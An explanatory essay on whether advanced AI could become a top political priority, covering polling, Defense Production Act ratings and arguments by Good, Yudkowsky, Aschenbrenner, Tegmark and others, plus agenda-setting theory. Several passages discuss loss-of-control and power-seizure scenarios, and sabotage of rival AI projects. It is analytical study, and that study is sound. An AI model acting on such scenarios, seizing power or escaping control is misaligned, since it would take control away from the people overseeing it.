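# Could political consensus form that developing advanced AI is the top priority?

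## What would it mean for AI development to be the top political priority?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human thought, such as writing, programming, planning or reading medical images. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build far more capable versions of it. Some writers and officials hold that developing advanced AI matters more than any other public aim, and some predict that governments and voters will agree. Whether that prediction is right depends partly on what would count as agreement, because people mean quite different things by "top priority".

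The goal is called either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including most of what a person can do at a desk. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. But in September 2026 the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its label for all AI, including systems far below that level.

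An earlier official text, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), also blurs the terms. In it, twelve commissioners who advise Congress on trade and security asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, a reference to the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs. Their definition of AGI begins with systems as good as people in all cognitive domains but ends with systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence.

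People who expect AGI within a few years point to how fast AI systems have improved at programming and mathematics, and to how much companies are spending on chips and data centres. They also point to the use of AI in AI research, which could make each generation of systems quicker to build than the last. Some forecasts have already failed. *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) listed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk among those who thought the first AGI could arrive in 2025. That year ended with no general agreement that it had. One missed date is weak evidence about later forecasts, but a government that reorganised itself around AGI would be taking a risk, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

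### Four measures of priority

A political priority can show up in salience, direction, money and authority. Salience is how important people think an issue is, whatever they want done about it. Direction is what they want done, which for AI could mean building it faster, restraining it or stopping it. Money is the share of national income, or of the public budget, that goes to the aim. Authority is the special legal powers that a government uses to pursue it. A mobilisation is a rapid shift of money, people and legal powers to one national aim.

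Some of these can be present without the others. The commissioners proposed a direction (a race), money (multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies) and authority (a priority rating for AI supplies), but their proposal doesn't require voters to care about AI.

### Salience and direction

Pollsters usually measure salience with an open question. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without listing possible answers. In 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries a very similar question. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), politics was the top answer in the United States and only eight other countries.

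An issue can rank as the public's top concern whether most people name it or fewer than a third do. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, 86% of Americans named an economic problem in February 2009, during the financial crisis, compared with 31% in September 2026. The most common non-economic answer that autumn was government, at 26%, while technology, the category closest to AI, was at 1%.

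Questions that ask about each issue separately give much higher numbers, since respondents don't have to choose between issues. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) shows that in April 2026 more than 60% of Americans called each of five things "a very big problem": money in politics, the cost of health care, inflation, the budget deficit and the two parties' inability to work together. AI would therefore not rank first even if 60% said the same of it. Pollsters can also ask voters how much each issue matters to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led on that measure in October.

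The wording of the question can also affect the answers. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, noted that few Americans named global warming or the environment in answer to the standard question, but found more concern when they used a new version of it. AI may be similar, since much of the harm people fear from it lies in the future. However, Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that asking about an "issue" instead of a "problem" produced "strikingly similar" answers, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

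The trouble goes deeper than wording. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the standard question mixes up how much an issue matters to someone with how far current policy is from what that person wants. In a simple version of his model, each issue gets a score:

score = b × |S − Q|

Here b is the weight a person gives the issue, S is the policy that person wants and Q is the policy in force. The person names whichever issue has the highest score. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap between S and Q counts, so someone who wants much more of something and someone who wants much less of it can give a pollster the same answer.

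Suppose AI policy runs on a scale from 0 (stop) to 10 (build at full speed), and current policy is at 5. One voter wants 9 and another wants 1, so each is 4 points from current policy. Both give AI a weight of 0.5, and multiplying the gap by the weight gives each a score of 2. If health care scores 1.5 for both, both name AI as their top priority. If the government then speeds up and policy moves to 8, the first voter's score for AI drops to 0.5 and she names health care instead. The second voter's score rises to 3.5, and he still names AI.

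If people react mainly to policy, then when a government builds AI quickly, most of those who still name AI as the most important problem should be people who want it slowed. Wlezien allows that people may react to outcomes instead. In data from 1973 to 2000, he found that more people named economic problems when the economy weakened, and more named foreign policy when Americans' dislike of Russia grew. For AI, the outcomes could be lost jobs or a rival's breakthrough, which would push opinion in different directions.

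Overall concern about an issue can stay nearly constant while concern within each party changes sharply, as Pew's figures on inflation show. Between May 2024 and April 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Americans who called inflation a very big problem barely moved, from 62% to 66%. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, it fell from 80% to 55%, while among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, it rose from 46% to 74%.

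The same point applies to AI in a hypothetical example where two countries each have 1,000 voters, and 400 in each call AI the main issue. In the first country, 300 of those 400 want AI built faster and 100 want it restrained. In the second, the numbers are reversed. A pollster who asked only the open question about the main issue would report 40% for AI in both countries. But a politician seeking the votes of the people who care most about AI would promise a national AI programme in the first country and a moratorium in the second.

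Suppose that, of the other 600 voters in the first country, 420 mildly prefer restraint and 180 mildly prefer speed. Then 520 of the 1,000 voters lean towards restraint, although those who care most favour speed by three to one. Which group wins depends on whether the 420 ever have a reason to act on a mild preference, which a large data centre near their homes might give them.

An issue's salience also depends on what other problems there are. An economic crisis or a pandemic can push immigration off voters' minds even when nothing about immigration has changed, according to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. AI could become voters' top concern because other problems had eased, then lose that place in the next recession.

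### Money and authority

Spending is easier to measure than opinion, but how large it looks depends on what it is compared with. A hypothetical public AI programme of $100 billion a year would equal about 0.3% of the US economy, which is a little over $30 trillion, or about 1.4% of federal spending, which is about $7 trillion. It would not be the government's largest programme.

Public spending on AI is better evidence of a political choice than private spending, because a legislature has to appropriate the money and could have spent it on something else. Private companies pay for most AI development in the United States, in the hope of profit, and they need no political agreement to do so. A country can therefore spend an unusually large share of its income on AI even if its legislature has never voted to make AI a priority.

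The main American example of priority through legal authority is the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that lets the government have its orders filled first at private factories. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules, an order can be rated DO or DX. DO orders take precedence over unrated orders, and DX orders take precedence over both DO and unrated orders. All DX orders rank equally with one another.

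Suppose a factory that makes large electrical transformers has an unrated order from a city utility, a DO-rated order from an army base and a DX-rated order from an AI data centre. If it cannot fill all three on time, it must fill the data centre's order first, then the base's, then the city's. According to *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), a guide from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the factory has ten working days to accept or reject a DX order in writing, and fifteen for a DO order. It may not make its acceptance conditional on finding the materials. It can then put the same rating on its own orders for steel and copper, which passes the priority down the supply chain.

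No company can give itself a rating. The Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must first determine in writing that a programme needs this support for the national defence, and an authorised agency must then approve the use of ratings. According to a one-page industry guide distributed by NDIA, a defence trade association, the vast majority of Defense Department contracts have DO ratings. The Secretary of Defense grants DX ratings to very few programmes.

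The commissioners wanted a DX rating for items across the whole "artificial intelligence ecosystem", which would put orders for chips, servers and perhaps power equipment ahead of most of the military's own orders. A DX rating is valuable because few orders have one. If thousands of AI orders carried the rating, they would compete with each other and with the few weapons programmes that already have it.

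A rating only changes the order in which factories serve customers. It doesn't add factories or money. It also has no legal force outside the United States, according to BIS, so it could not compel the plants in Taiwan that make most of the world's most advanced chips.

The powers behind the rating are narrower than they once were, and Congress has to keep renewing them. In 1953 Congress let several of the act's original powers expire, including those to requisition property, set prices and wages, and settle labour disputes. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals of the act since 1950 and says it lapsed as recently as October and November 2025.

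Congress may further narrow the remaining priority power. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the president use it only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0. If it became law, a president who wanted to put AI orders first would have to tie them to one of those emergencies.

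Using the Defense Production Act for an aim does not show that the aim comes first. Recent presidents have invoked the act for vaccines, clean energy and minerals. According to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, President Trump used its financial incentive provisions for oil on 22 October 2026. Special powers are a sign of top priority only when a government grants them for one aim and denies them to most others.

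### Whose agreement a mobilisation needs

Elite consensus is agreement among people who hold office, control money, have expertise, or shape what the public hears. Mass consensus is agreement among the general public. A permissive consensus is weaker, because the public neither demands a policy nor resists it. Most government programmes have something like a permissive consensus, since few voters have a view on them.

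Every mobilisation needs some elite consensus, because officials and legislators control the money and the legal powers. How much public support it also needs depends on who bears the cost and on how many veto points there are, meaning places where opponents can block a project, such as a Senate vote or a county zoning board. A programme that spends borrowed money in a few laboratories can probably go ahead if the public tolerates it or has never heard of it. A programme that raises taxes or electricity bills, or needs land and power lines in hundreds of counties, needs active public support, or at least enough to outlast the objections, because many more people have a reason to object and an opportunity to do so.

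The commission is a small example of elite agreement across party lines. All 12 members, Republicans and Democrats, voted to approve the report. They chose ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important and listed the AGI programme first. But the panel advises on China, and the report was about China. Its members also had no budget to divide, so their choice was easier than the one facing legislators who must cut something else to pay for AI.

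People could all agree that AI is the most important political issue and still disagree about whether to build it. A campaigner who wants to shut down every large AI project can sincerely call AI the most important issue, but will reject the claim that building it is the most important task. The commissioners made this second claim. They wrote of "racing to and acquiring" AGI, and neither of the two actions they spelled out for Congress concerns safety.

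"Building AI safely is the most important task" may well be the statement that attracts the widest support, but its supporters would disagree once safety required a delay. Suppose that proper testing would delay an American system by two years, and that a Chinese company would finish its own in the meantime. Some supporters would wait, because they would consider an unsafe system a failure at the task. Others would go ahead, because they fear a rival's unsafe system more than their own.

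## Who has argued that building advanced AI should come first, and why?

The commissioners who asked Congress for an AGI programme in 2024 were thinking about competition with China. But people had argued that advanced AI should come first long before China was a serious competitor. Some said that a superintelligent machine could solve humanity's other problems, others that whoever built it first would decide everything that followed, and others that somebody would build it anyway.

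### A machine that could solve the other problems

The best-known early version of this argument comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Such a machine, now called a superintelligence, would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

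He reasoned that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, but on one condition. The machine had to be, as Good put it, "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine much more intelligent than people could solve most of the problems that people now work on.
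2. People can build one fairly soon if they try.
3. The machine will do what its builders want, or at least what is good for people.
4. Having it sooner is worth more than anything else the same money and talent could achieve.
5. Therefore building it should come first.

The argument depends most on the premise that people could control a superintelligence. Those who most fear superintelligence already agree that it would be very powerful, and they fear it for that reason. Good himself seems to have stopped believing that control was possible. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

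Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, took the argument further as a teenager in the 1990s. He and others used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that he had failed to work out the meaning of life and had adopted an interim one, "Find the Meaning via Singularity". He reasoned that a superintelligence would understand better than people what is worth doing, so creating one came before every other goal. He was confident that it would be ethical, because a mind able to question all its goals would look for the right ones. He believed that human lives had objective meaning, but if they turned out to have none, he would have no ethical objection to machines using people as spare atoms.

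By the time he wrote *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky also had a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, for building a self-improving AI. He expected nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, to produce weapons that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted the AI to exist first. Neither the AI nor a nanotechnological war had come by 2010.

Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to put AI above everything else, regarded public attention mainly as a threat and did not want a political mobilisation. He hoped for "no interference from politicians" and for a public that would either favour the project or take no action against it, which is a permissive consensus. He expected a substantial part of the population to react badly to the idea, but thought the United States was unlikely to ban AI research completely unless the Singularity became a major public issue. If lawmakers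 got in the way, he was prepared to move the work to Australia or China.

Yudkowsky soon became less sure of the premise about control. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and works towards it. But he also recalled having once been sure that a superintelligence would be ethical, and now accepted that it might have no particular reason to be fond of people. The Singularity Institute, which he helped to start that year, later turned to prevention. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky now campaigns for an international halt to the work he once wanted to speed up.

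A rough calculation shows when delaying superintelligence would save lives. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. If we assume, generously, that a superintelligence under human control would prevent all of those deaths, and that one out of control would kill everybody, then a year's delay would mean 60 million preventable deaths. The delay would still save lives in expectation if people used the year to reduce the risk of losing control by more than 0.75 percentage points, since 0.75% of 8 billion is 60 million. Waiting would therefore be better if a year of safety research cut the risk from 10% to 8%, but not if it only cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting.

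### The claim that somebody will build it anyway

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought better automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that bans it only ensures somebody else gets it first.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, combined the same idea with a forecast about politics. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarises a *Wired* interview in which he was already making the forecast. His fullest short statement of it is *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper from when he was directing a project in Xiamen, China, to build an artificial brain. He expected people to split into "Cosmists", who want to build "artilects" (his word for machines with godlike intelligence), and "Terrans", who want to prevent it. A third group, the "Cyborgs", would want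 to become artilects themselves by adding parts to their brains.

De Garis gave the Cosmists several reasons for thinking nobody could stop them. Curiosity is part of human nature. Intelligent robots would become the world's largest industry, too big to halt. Neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead. The main reason he gave the Terrans for opposing artilects was that the machines might come to see people as pests and wipe them out.

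He predicted that this question would dominate global politics in the twenty-first century, as the question of who should own capital had dominated the nineteenth and twentieth. Political parties would form around it. Opponents would then assassinate the heads of AI companies and sabotage robot factories, and finally a war between the two sides would kill billions of people. He therefore expected the highest possible salience, with people still bitterly divided on direction.

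De Garis's evidence for this was thin. He got the death toll by extending a line through the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, and no war since 1945 has come close to that line. He also expected a handheld device to store one bit of information on each atom by about 2020, and no such device exists. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (2000), who at the time still wanted to build a superintelligence, called the projections and remedies of de Garis and another AI pessimist, Bill Joy, "utterly unrealistic".

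De Garis reports in his paper that he usually ended his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would decide to wipe it out. Between 40% and 60% normally said yes. These audiences were not representative of the public, since they had chosen to attend a talk on artificial brains and had just listened to him for an hour or so. Still, about half of them were willing to accept a risk of extinction that the question stated outright, and de Garis believed that most, like him, felt torn.

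The inevitability argument doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to make AI a priority. If superintelligence will arrive whatever a country does, the country could spend its money on something else and wait. The case for building first also needs the premise that it matters who builds it. De Garis's own story is also hard to reconcile with inevitability. His Terrans go to war because they think they can stop the Cosmists, and he didn't regard them as foolish.

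Critics also question whether the momentum is beyond anyone's control. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in *The AGI Mythology* that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse for inaction. Yet AI Now pointed out that recent American administrations have used investment, executive authority and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead. If such policies supply part of the momentum, governments could reduce it by changing them.

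The history of other technologies supports both sides. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, and no country has tried to gain an advantage by allowing it. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Superintelligence would be more tempting than either, but large AI projects need huge data centres, which are harder to hide than a laboratory.

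### Predictions of a moment when everyone agrees

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, hoped that a single event would win people over. He called it an "AGI Sputnik", after the Soviet satellite that set off the space race in 1957. LessWrong's wiki entry *AGI Sputnik moment* describes it as a demonstration that would convince non-specialists that AGI was practical. The entry adds that the comparison isn't meant to imply government funding, though that followed the real Sputnik. Goertzel wanted such a demonstration partly to raise money for OpenCog, his own AGI project. According to the entry on the older LessWrong Wiki, the expected flood of investment would put computer-science approaches ahead of attempts to simulate the brain.

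Goertzel and a co-author, Joel Pitt, also thought that research would then move so fast that regulating it would be "either futile or dangerous", according to LessWrong. But a demonstration that drew attention to AGI might not create support for building it, since people who learn that AGI is possible may want to stop it. The wiki entry gives the victory of IBM's Deep Blue computer over the chess champion Garry Kasparov as an example of a smaller Sputnik moment, and no national AI programme on the scale of the space race followed that.

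Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a far more detailed prediction in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He insisted that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that it was about what would happen rather than what should. He predicted the following steps.

| When | What Aschenbrenner expected |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | Shocking gains in capability. AI outperforms people with PhDs at raw problem-solving and brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year |
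| No date | The first terrifying demonstrations, such as AI that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself |
| Around 2026–27 | A sombre mood in Washington, where officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | A government project, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site and trillions of dollars from Congress |
| 2028–29 | An intelligence explosion, as AI systems take over AI research |
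| By 2030 | Superintelligence |

If the first shocks did not change minds, he expected more in 2027–28, when AI agents would begin to automate software engineering and other office work. He also thought the discovery of Chinese spies in American AI companies could finally persuade Congress.

He described an elite consensus "among the leading scientists and executives and government officials", like the one among physicists before the atomic bomb project. He hardly mentioned voters, except to say that they would be scared. He expected the project to put the American economy on a wartime footing, but wrote nothing about who would pay higher taxes or live near the new power stations. He cited the response to Covid, which did require the public to accept heavy burdens, as evidence that Washington can change its mind within weeks.

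Aschenbrenner also left open what form the project would finally take. It might be outright nationalisation, or it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with companies merging more or less voluntarily. The details he did specify, which were merged laboratories, a secure site and trillions of dollars from Congress, are a fairer test of his forecast, because the AI companies already sell to the government and almost any closer arrangement could generously be called "The Project". None of the three existed by October 2026, though his forecast runs to 2028.

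He was less neutral than "descriptive" suggests. Most of the chapter argues for the project, and he wanted it to start early. He argued that only a government could keep Chinese spies from stealing the technology, and that no company's chief executive should command the most powerful weapon in the world. He left open whether the project would be run well. Someone could therefore accept his whole timetable and still campaign against the project.

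### The race to be first

Behind most of Aschenbrenner's reasons, and behind the commission's proposal, is an argument about rivalry:

1. Whoever first builds superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
2. A rival is trying to build it, or soon will.
3. The world would be worse if the rival won.
4. A national effort would make the rival less likely to win.
5. Therefore the country should make that effort before anything else.

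The argument for putting AI first depends mostly on the premise that the leading country would gain a decisive advantage. If the country in second place could catch up within a year or two, losing would be like losing a market, which is costly but doesn't justify a national emergency. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months could be decisive in a war and that superintelligence would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, made a milder claim when the commission published its report, telling Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The chance of such a shift would justify a large investment in AI, but it is a weak reason to put AI ahead of everything else.

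Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who leads the Future of Life Institute, rejects the assumption in both versions that the winner will control what it has built. In his essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he called the contest a "suicide race". He argues that, unlike in an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, both sides lose if either one finishes, because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. He proposes that the United States and China each impose safety standards on their own companies, for their own protection, while continuing to build narrower AI tools.

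A made-up example shows where Tegmark and the supporters of a race disagree. Suppose a country values its own controlled superintelligence at +10, a rival's at −10, one that nobody controls at −100, and a world without any at 0, and that whoever builds it has a 90% chance of keeping control. Building it first is then worth −1 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100), and letting the rival build it is worth −19. Both are worse than nobody building it, but if the rival is certain to go ahead, the country does better by racing and winning.

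That result changes if a race makes the builders careless. If that carelessness cuts the chance of control to 70%, winning is worth −23, which is worse than letting a careful rival win. The case for racing therefore holds only if the rival is dangerous, nobody can persuade it to stop, and the race doesn't do much damage to safety.

Aschenbrenner replies that a race will happen anyway, and that private companies would run it less safely than a government. Because companies compete, none of them can slow down alone without falling behind. A single national project with a clear lead over China could use some of that lead to delay a risky training run for a few months. The point about companies is fair, but a national project helps only if its lead is large, and a rival that sees a Manhattan Project for AI has a strong reason to speed up. Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government would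 handle such decisions competently.

Another objection is that a rival might attack. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) made it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that China would do better to stop an American crash programme, because the United States would dominate China if the programme succeeded, and China would suffer with everyone else if the Americans lost control of the AI. China could start by spying on the programme, then use cyberattacks to ruin its training runs, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. The three writers called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

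They agree with the argument for racing that being first could bring a decisive advantage. But they object that the more decisive the advantage, the greater the risks a rival will take to prevent it. The three writers still want the United States to compete with China by making more of its own chips and drones, and to keep advanced AI away from terrorists, but without an open bid for a monopoly on superintelligence.

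Aschenbrenner had expected attacks too, and he saw them as a reason for the project, since no company can defend itself against a foreign intelligence service or protect its buildings from an army. His argument is stronger for theft than for bombing, because guards and background checks can keep spies out, but a data centre that uses as much power as a city is a large target that can't be moved.

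Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to start. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they compared an American national project with three alternatives: an internationally agreed halt, light regulation of private companies, and mutual threats of sabotage. They argued that a national project could end in disaster if its builders lost control of the AI, a threatened rival started a war, or a small group in charge used the AI to seize power. They preferred to build the legal and technical means for a halt. They also doubted that threats of sabotage would keep the peace for long, partly because governments may not be able to tell how far a rival's AI has advanced.

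Aschenbrenner thought private development carried a greater danger of a seizure of power than a government project. He believed a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, laws and the habits of the armed forces have restrained the American military for generations. He suggested the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, because Congress had not known about the original Manhattan Project. He admitted that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

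## How does an issue become a country's first priority?

Ben Goertzel expected one impressive demonstration to win people over to AGI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a series of frightening ones to persuade Washington. Both assumed that a shock produces attention and that attention produces support for building AGI. Political scientists have studied both steps for decades, and either one can fail.

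Most of their theories also explain only how an issue gets onto the agenda, the list of issues that officials are seriously working on. Aschenbrenner's prediction goes further, because a government can have dozens of issues on its agenda at once but only one first priority.

### Windows and shocks

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, set out one of the most widely used theories in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, the theory is meant for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon described three "streams" of activity, which run mostly independently of one another:

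- In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. A disaster can have this effect, and so can complaints about an existing programme.
- In the policy stream, experts and officials work out proposals. The strongest, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), are thorough, technically workable and easy to carry out.
- In the politics stream, elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood make politicians more or less willing to act.

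A policy window opens when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and policymakers have both a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows close before anyone can use them, because attention shifts to another problem. Advocates may therefore need a proposal ready before the problem becomes urgent.

The policy that follows a shock depends partly on which proposals are ready. Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack blacks out several American cities a month after an election. The AGI programme that the US-China commissioners proposed would be available, but so would plans to license AI companies or negotiate an international halt. Supporters of each plan would describe the blackout as the problem their plan solves, and alarm alone would not determine which one Congress passed.

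Kingdon drew on 247 interviews he conducted between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Interviews are good evidence of how people in government saw their own work, though these came from one country in one decade. The theory is also hard to test. After a law has passed, a researcher can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment that came before it. Predicting when a window will open is much harder.

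The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines focusing events as shocks that are sudden, rare and harmful. Sputnik harmed nobody, so it would count only under a looser definition that includes any sudden, visible event. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often tried to widen or contain the argument afterwards. After an oil spill, for instance, an environmental group might blame the whole industry, while the company might try to limit discussion to the one ship.

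Getting attention did not always lead to a new law. In *After Disaster*, Birkland contrasted two cases. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, public anger at the visible damage ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up spills. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and politicians were already sharply divided over nuclear power. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more, but the AI security incidents of 2026 resemble Three Mile Island in at least one way, because a break-in at a company's servers causes little visible damage.

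### Why attention fades or turns

Even a shock that everyone notices may not hold attention for long. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that the American public rarely stays focused on one domestic issue, even when the problem is serious and remains mostly unsolved. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Experts or interest groups are alarmed by a bad situation, but most of the public has not noticed it.
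2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the country can solve the problem.
3. People learn how much a solution would cost, and that some of them would have to give something up.
4. Interest falls as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The issue gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programmes from the earlier stages may carry on.

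Support for an AI mobilisation would be most vulnerable at the third stage of Downs's cycle, when voters learned how it would affect taxes or electricity bills. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, superintelligence arrives three or four years after the mood in Washington changes. If public interest followed the cycle, supporters would need to secure funding early and keep it after voters lost interest.

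Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested Downs's idea by counting how often the US government created or reorganised agencies in each policy area. They found cycles whose timing differed by area. Government activity usually peaked during or just after the height of public concern, as one would expect if politicians act while voters are watching. But new agencies were more often replaced by successors than left alone, so the government's work on an issue could outlast the public's interest in it. The match in timing does not show whether officials were responding to public concern or stirring it up.

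Downs was writing about domestic problems, so his cycle may not apply to a long rivalry with another country. It also fits the economy badly. Economic problems were high on Gallup's list in both 2009 and 2026, presumably because people feel prices and wages directly every week. AI might hold attention the same way if it kept affecting people's jobs, but then many of the people paying attention would want protection from it.

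*Anthony Downs, “Up and Down with Ecology”* (Gupta, 2015) makes clear that Downs's cycle is about attention. When attention returns to an issue, people may demand the opposite of what they demanded before. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) gives nuclear power as an example. In 1955 Americans believed that it would make electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, after governments and companies had spent billions of dollars on it, Americans were just as convinced that it was dangerous.

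The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used such cases to explain why policy can stay nearly the same for years and then change abruptly. They called their theory punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. Politicians can attend to only a few issues at a time, so they leave most of them to specialists, who usually agree on what an issue is about and make small adjustments. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* emphasizes how people define an issue and how it reaches the agenda. If critics redefine it, for example by presenting nuclear power as a safety problem instead of a source of cheap energy, politicians who had ignored it may get involved. The specialists then lose control of it, and policy can change quickly.

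Baumgartner and Jones later found a similar pattern in US federal budgets, where a few abrupt shifts stood out among many small changes. Party control, public opinion and economic growth did not explain the pattern. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that simply extend current AI policy, but it doesn't help predict the date or direction of the next abrupt shift. An AI industry that becomes a national priority as a source of growth could lose that position if people come to see it mainly as a threat to their jobs.

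### Leaders, voters and threats

Whether a new definition of an issue spreads depends partly on what political leaders say about it. John Zaller, an American political scientist, explained public opinion with three factors: people's existing values and party loyalties, how closely they follow politics, and the messages they receive from leaders through the media. In *The mainstream and polarization effects*, a chapter of his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, he distinguished two patterns.

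When leaders agree on a policy, the people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to support it, because they hear the leaders' message most often and hear little against it. Zaller called this the mainstream effect. His example is President Nixon's surprise decision in 1971 to control wages and prices, which went against the administration's earlier policy but won immediate praise from commentators of all political views. When leaders disagree, attentive people divide along the same lines as the leaders they trust, which Zaller called the polarisation effect.

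Support for the Vietnam War followed the mainstream pattern in 1964 but had become polarised by 1970, according to Zaller's results, as summarised in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. If opinion about AI worked the same way, informing the public better would produce agreement only if leaders already agreed. If the parties split over AI, the best-informed voters would be the furthest apart.

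*What Moves Public Opinion?*, by Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, supports part of this account. It compared television news with changes in Americans' policy preferences from one survey to the next. News commentators and experts strongly moved opinion towards the positions they took. Popular presidents also tended to move opinion their way, while unpopular presidents did not. Special interest groups tended to push opinion away from their positions. If voters see the heads of AI companies as a special interest, those executives may be poor advocates for a national AI programme.

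Zaller later accepted that he had paid too little attention to the limits of leaders' influence. He gave racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes as examples of attitudes that leaders often do not try to change, even when they would like to. Some of these opinions do not appear in polls until an event brings them out. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls showed no such deep commitment. Leaders may therefore be following an opinion they expect to surface later, which makes it hard to tell whether they are shaping public opinion or responding to it. Dislike of higher electricity bills could be a latent opinion of this kind.

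Leaders can also try to lift an issue out of ordinary politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School of security studies, called this "securitisation" in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they kept the traditional idea that security is about survival but asked how people turn an issue into a matter of survival. The issue can be military, environmental, economic, societal or political.

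A leader securitises an issue by claiming that it threatens the survival of something, such as a nation, and asking for measures that normal politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. If the audience accepts the claim, the leader can act outside the usual rules. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares such a claim to a promise, because making it changes the situation as well as describing it. The written finding on national defence required before a Defense Production Act rating is a legal version of the same step.

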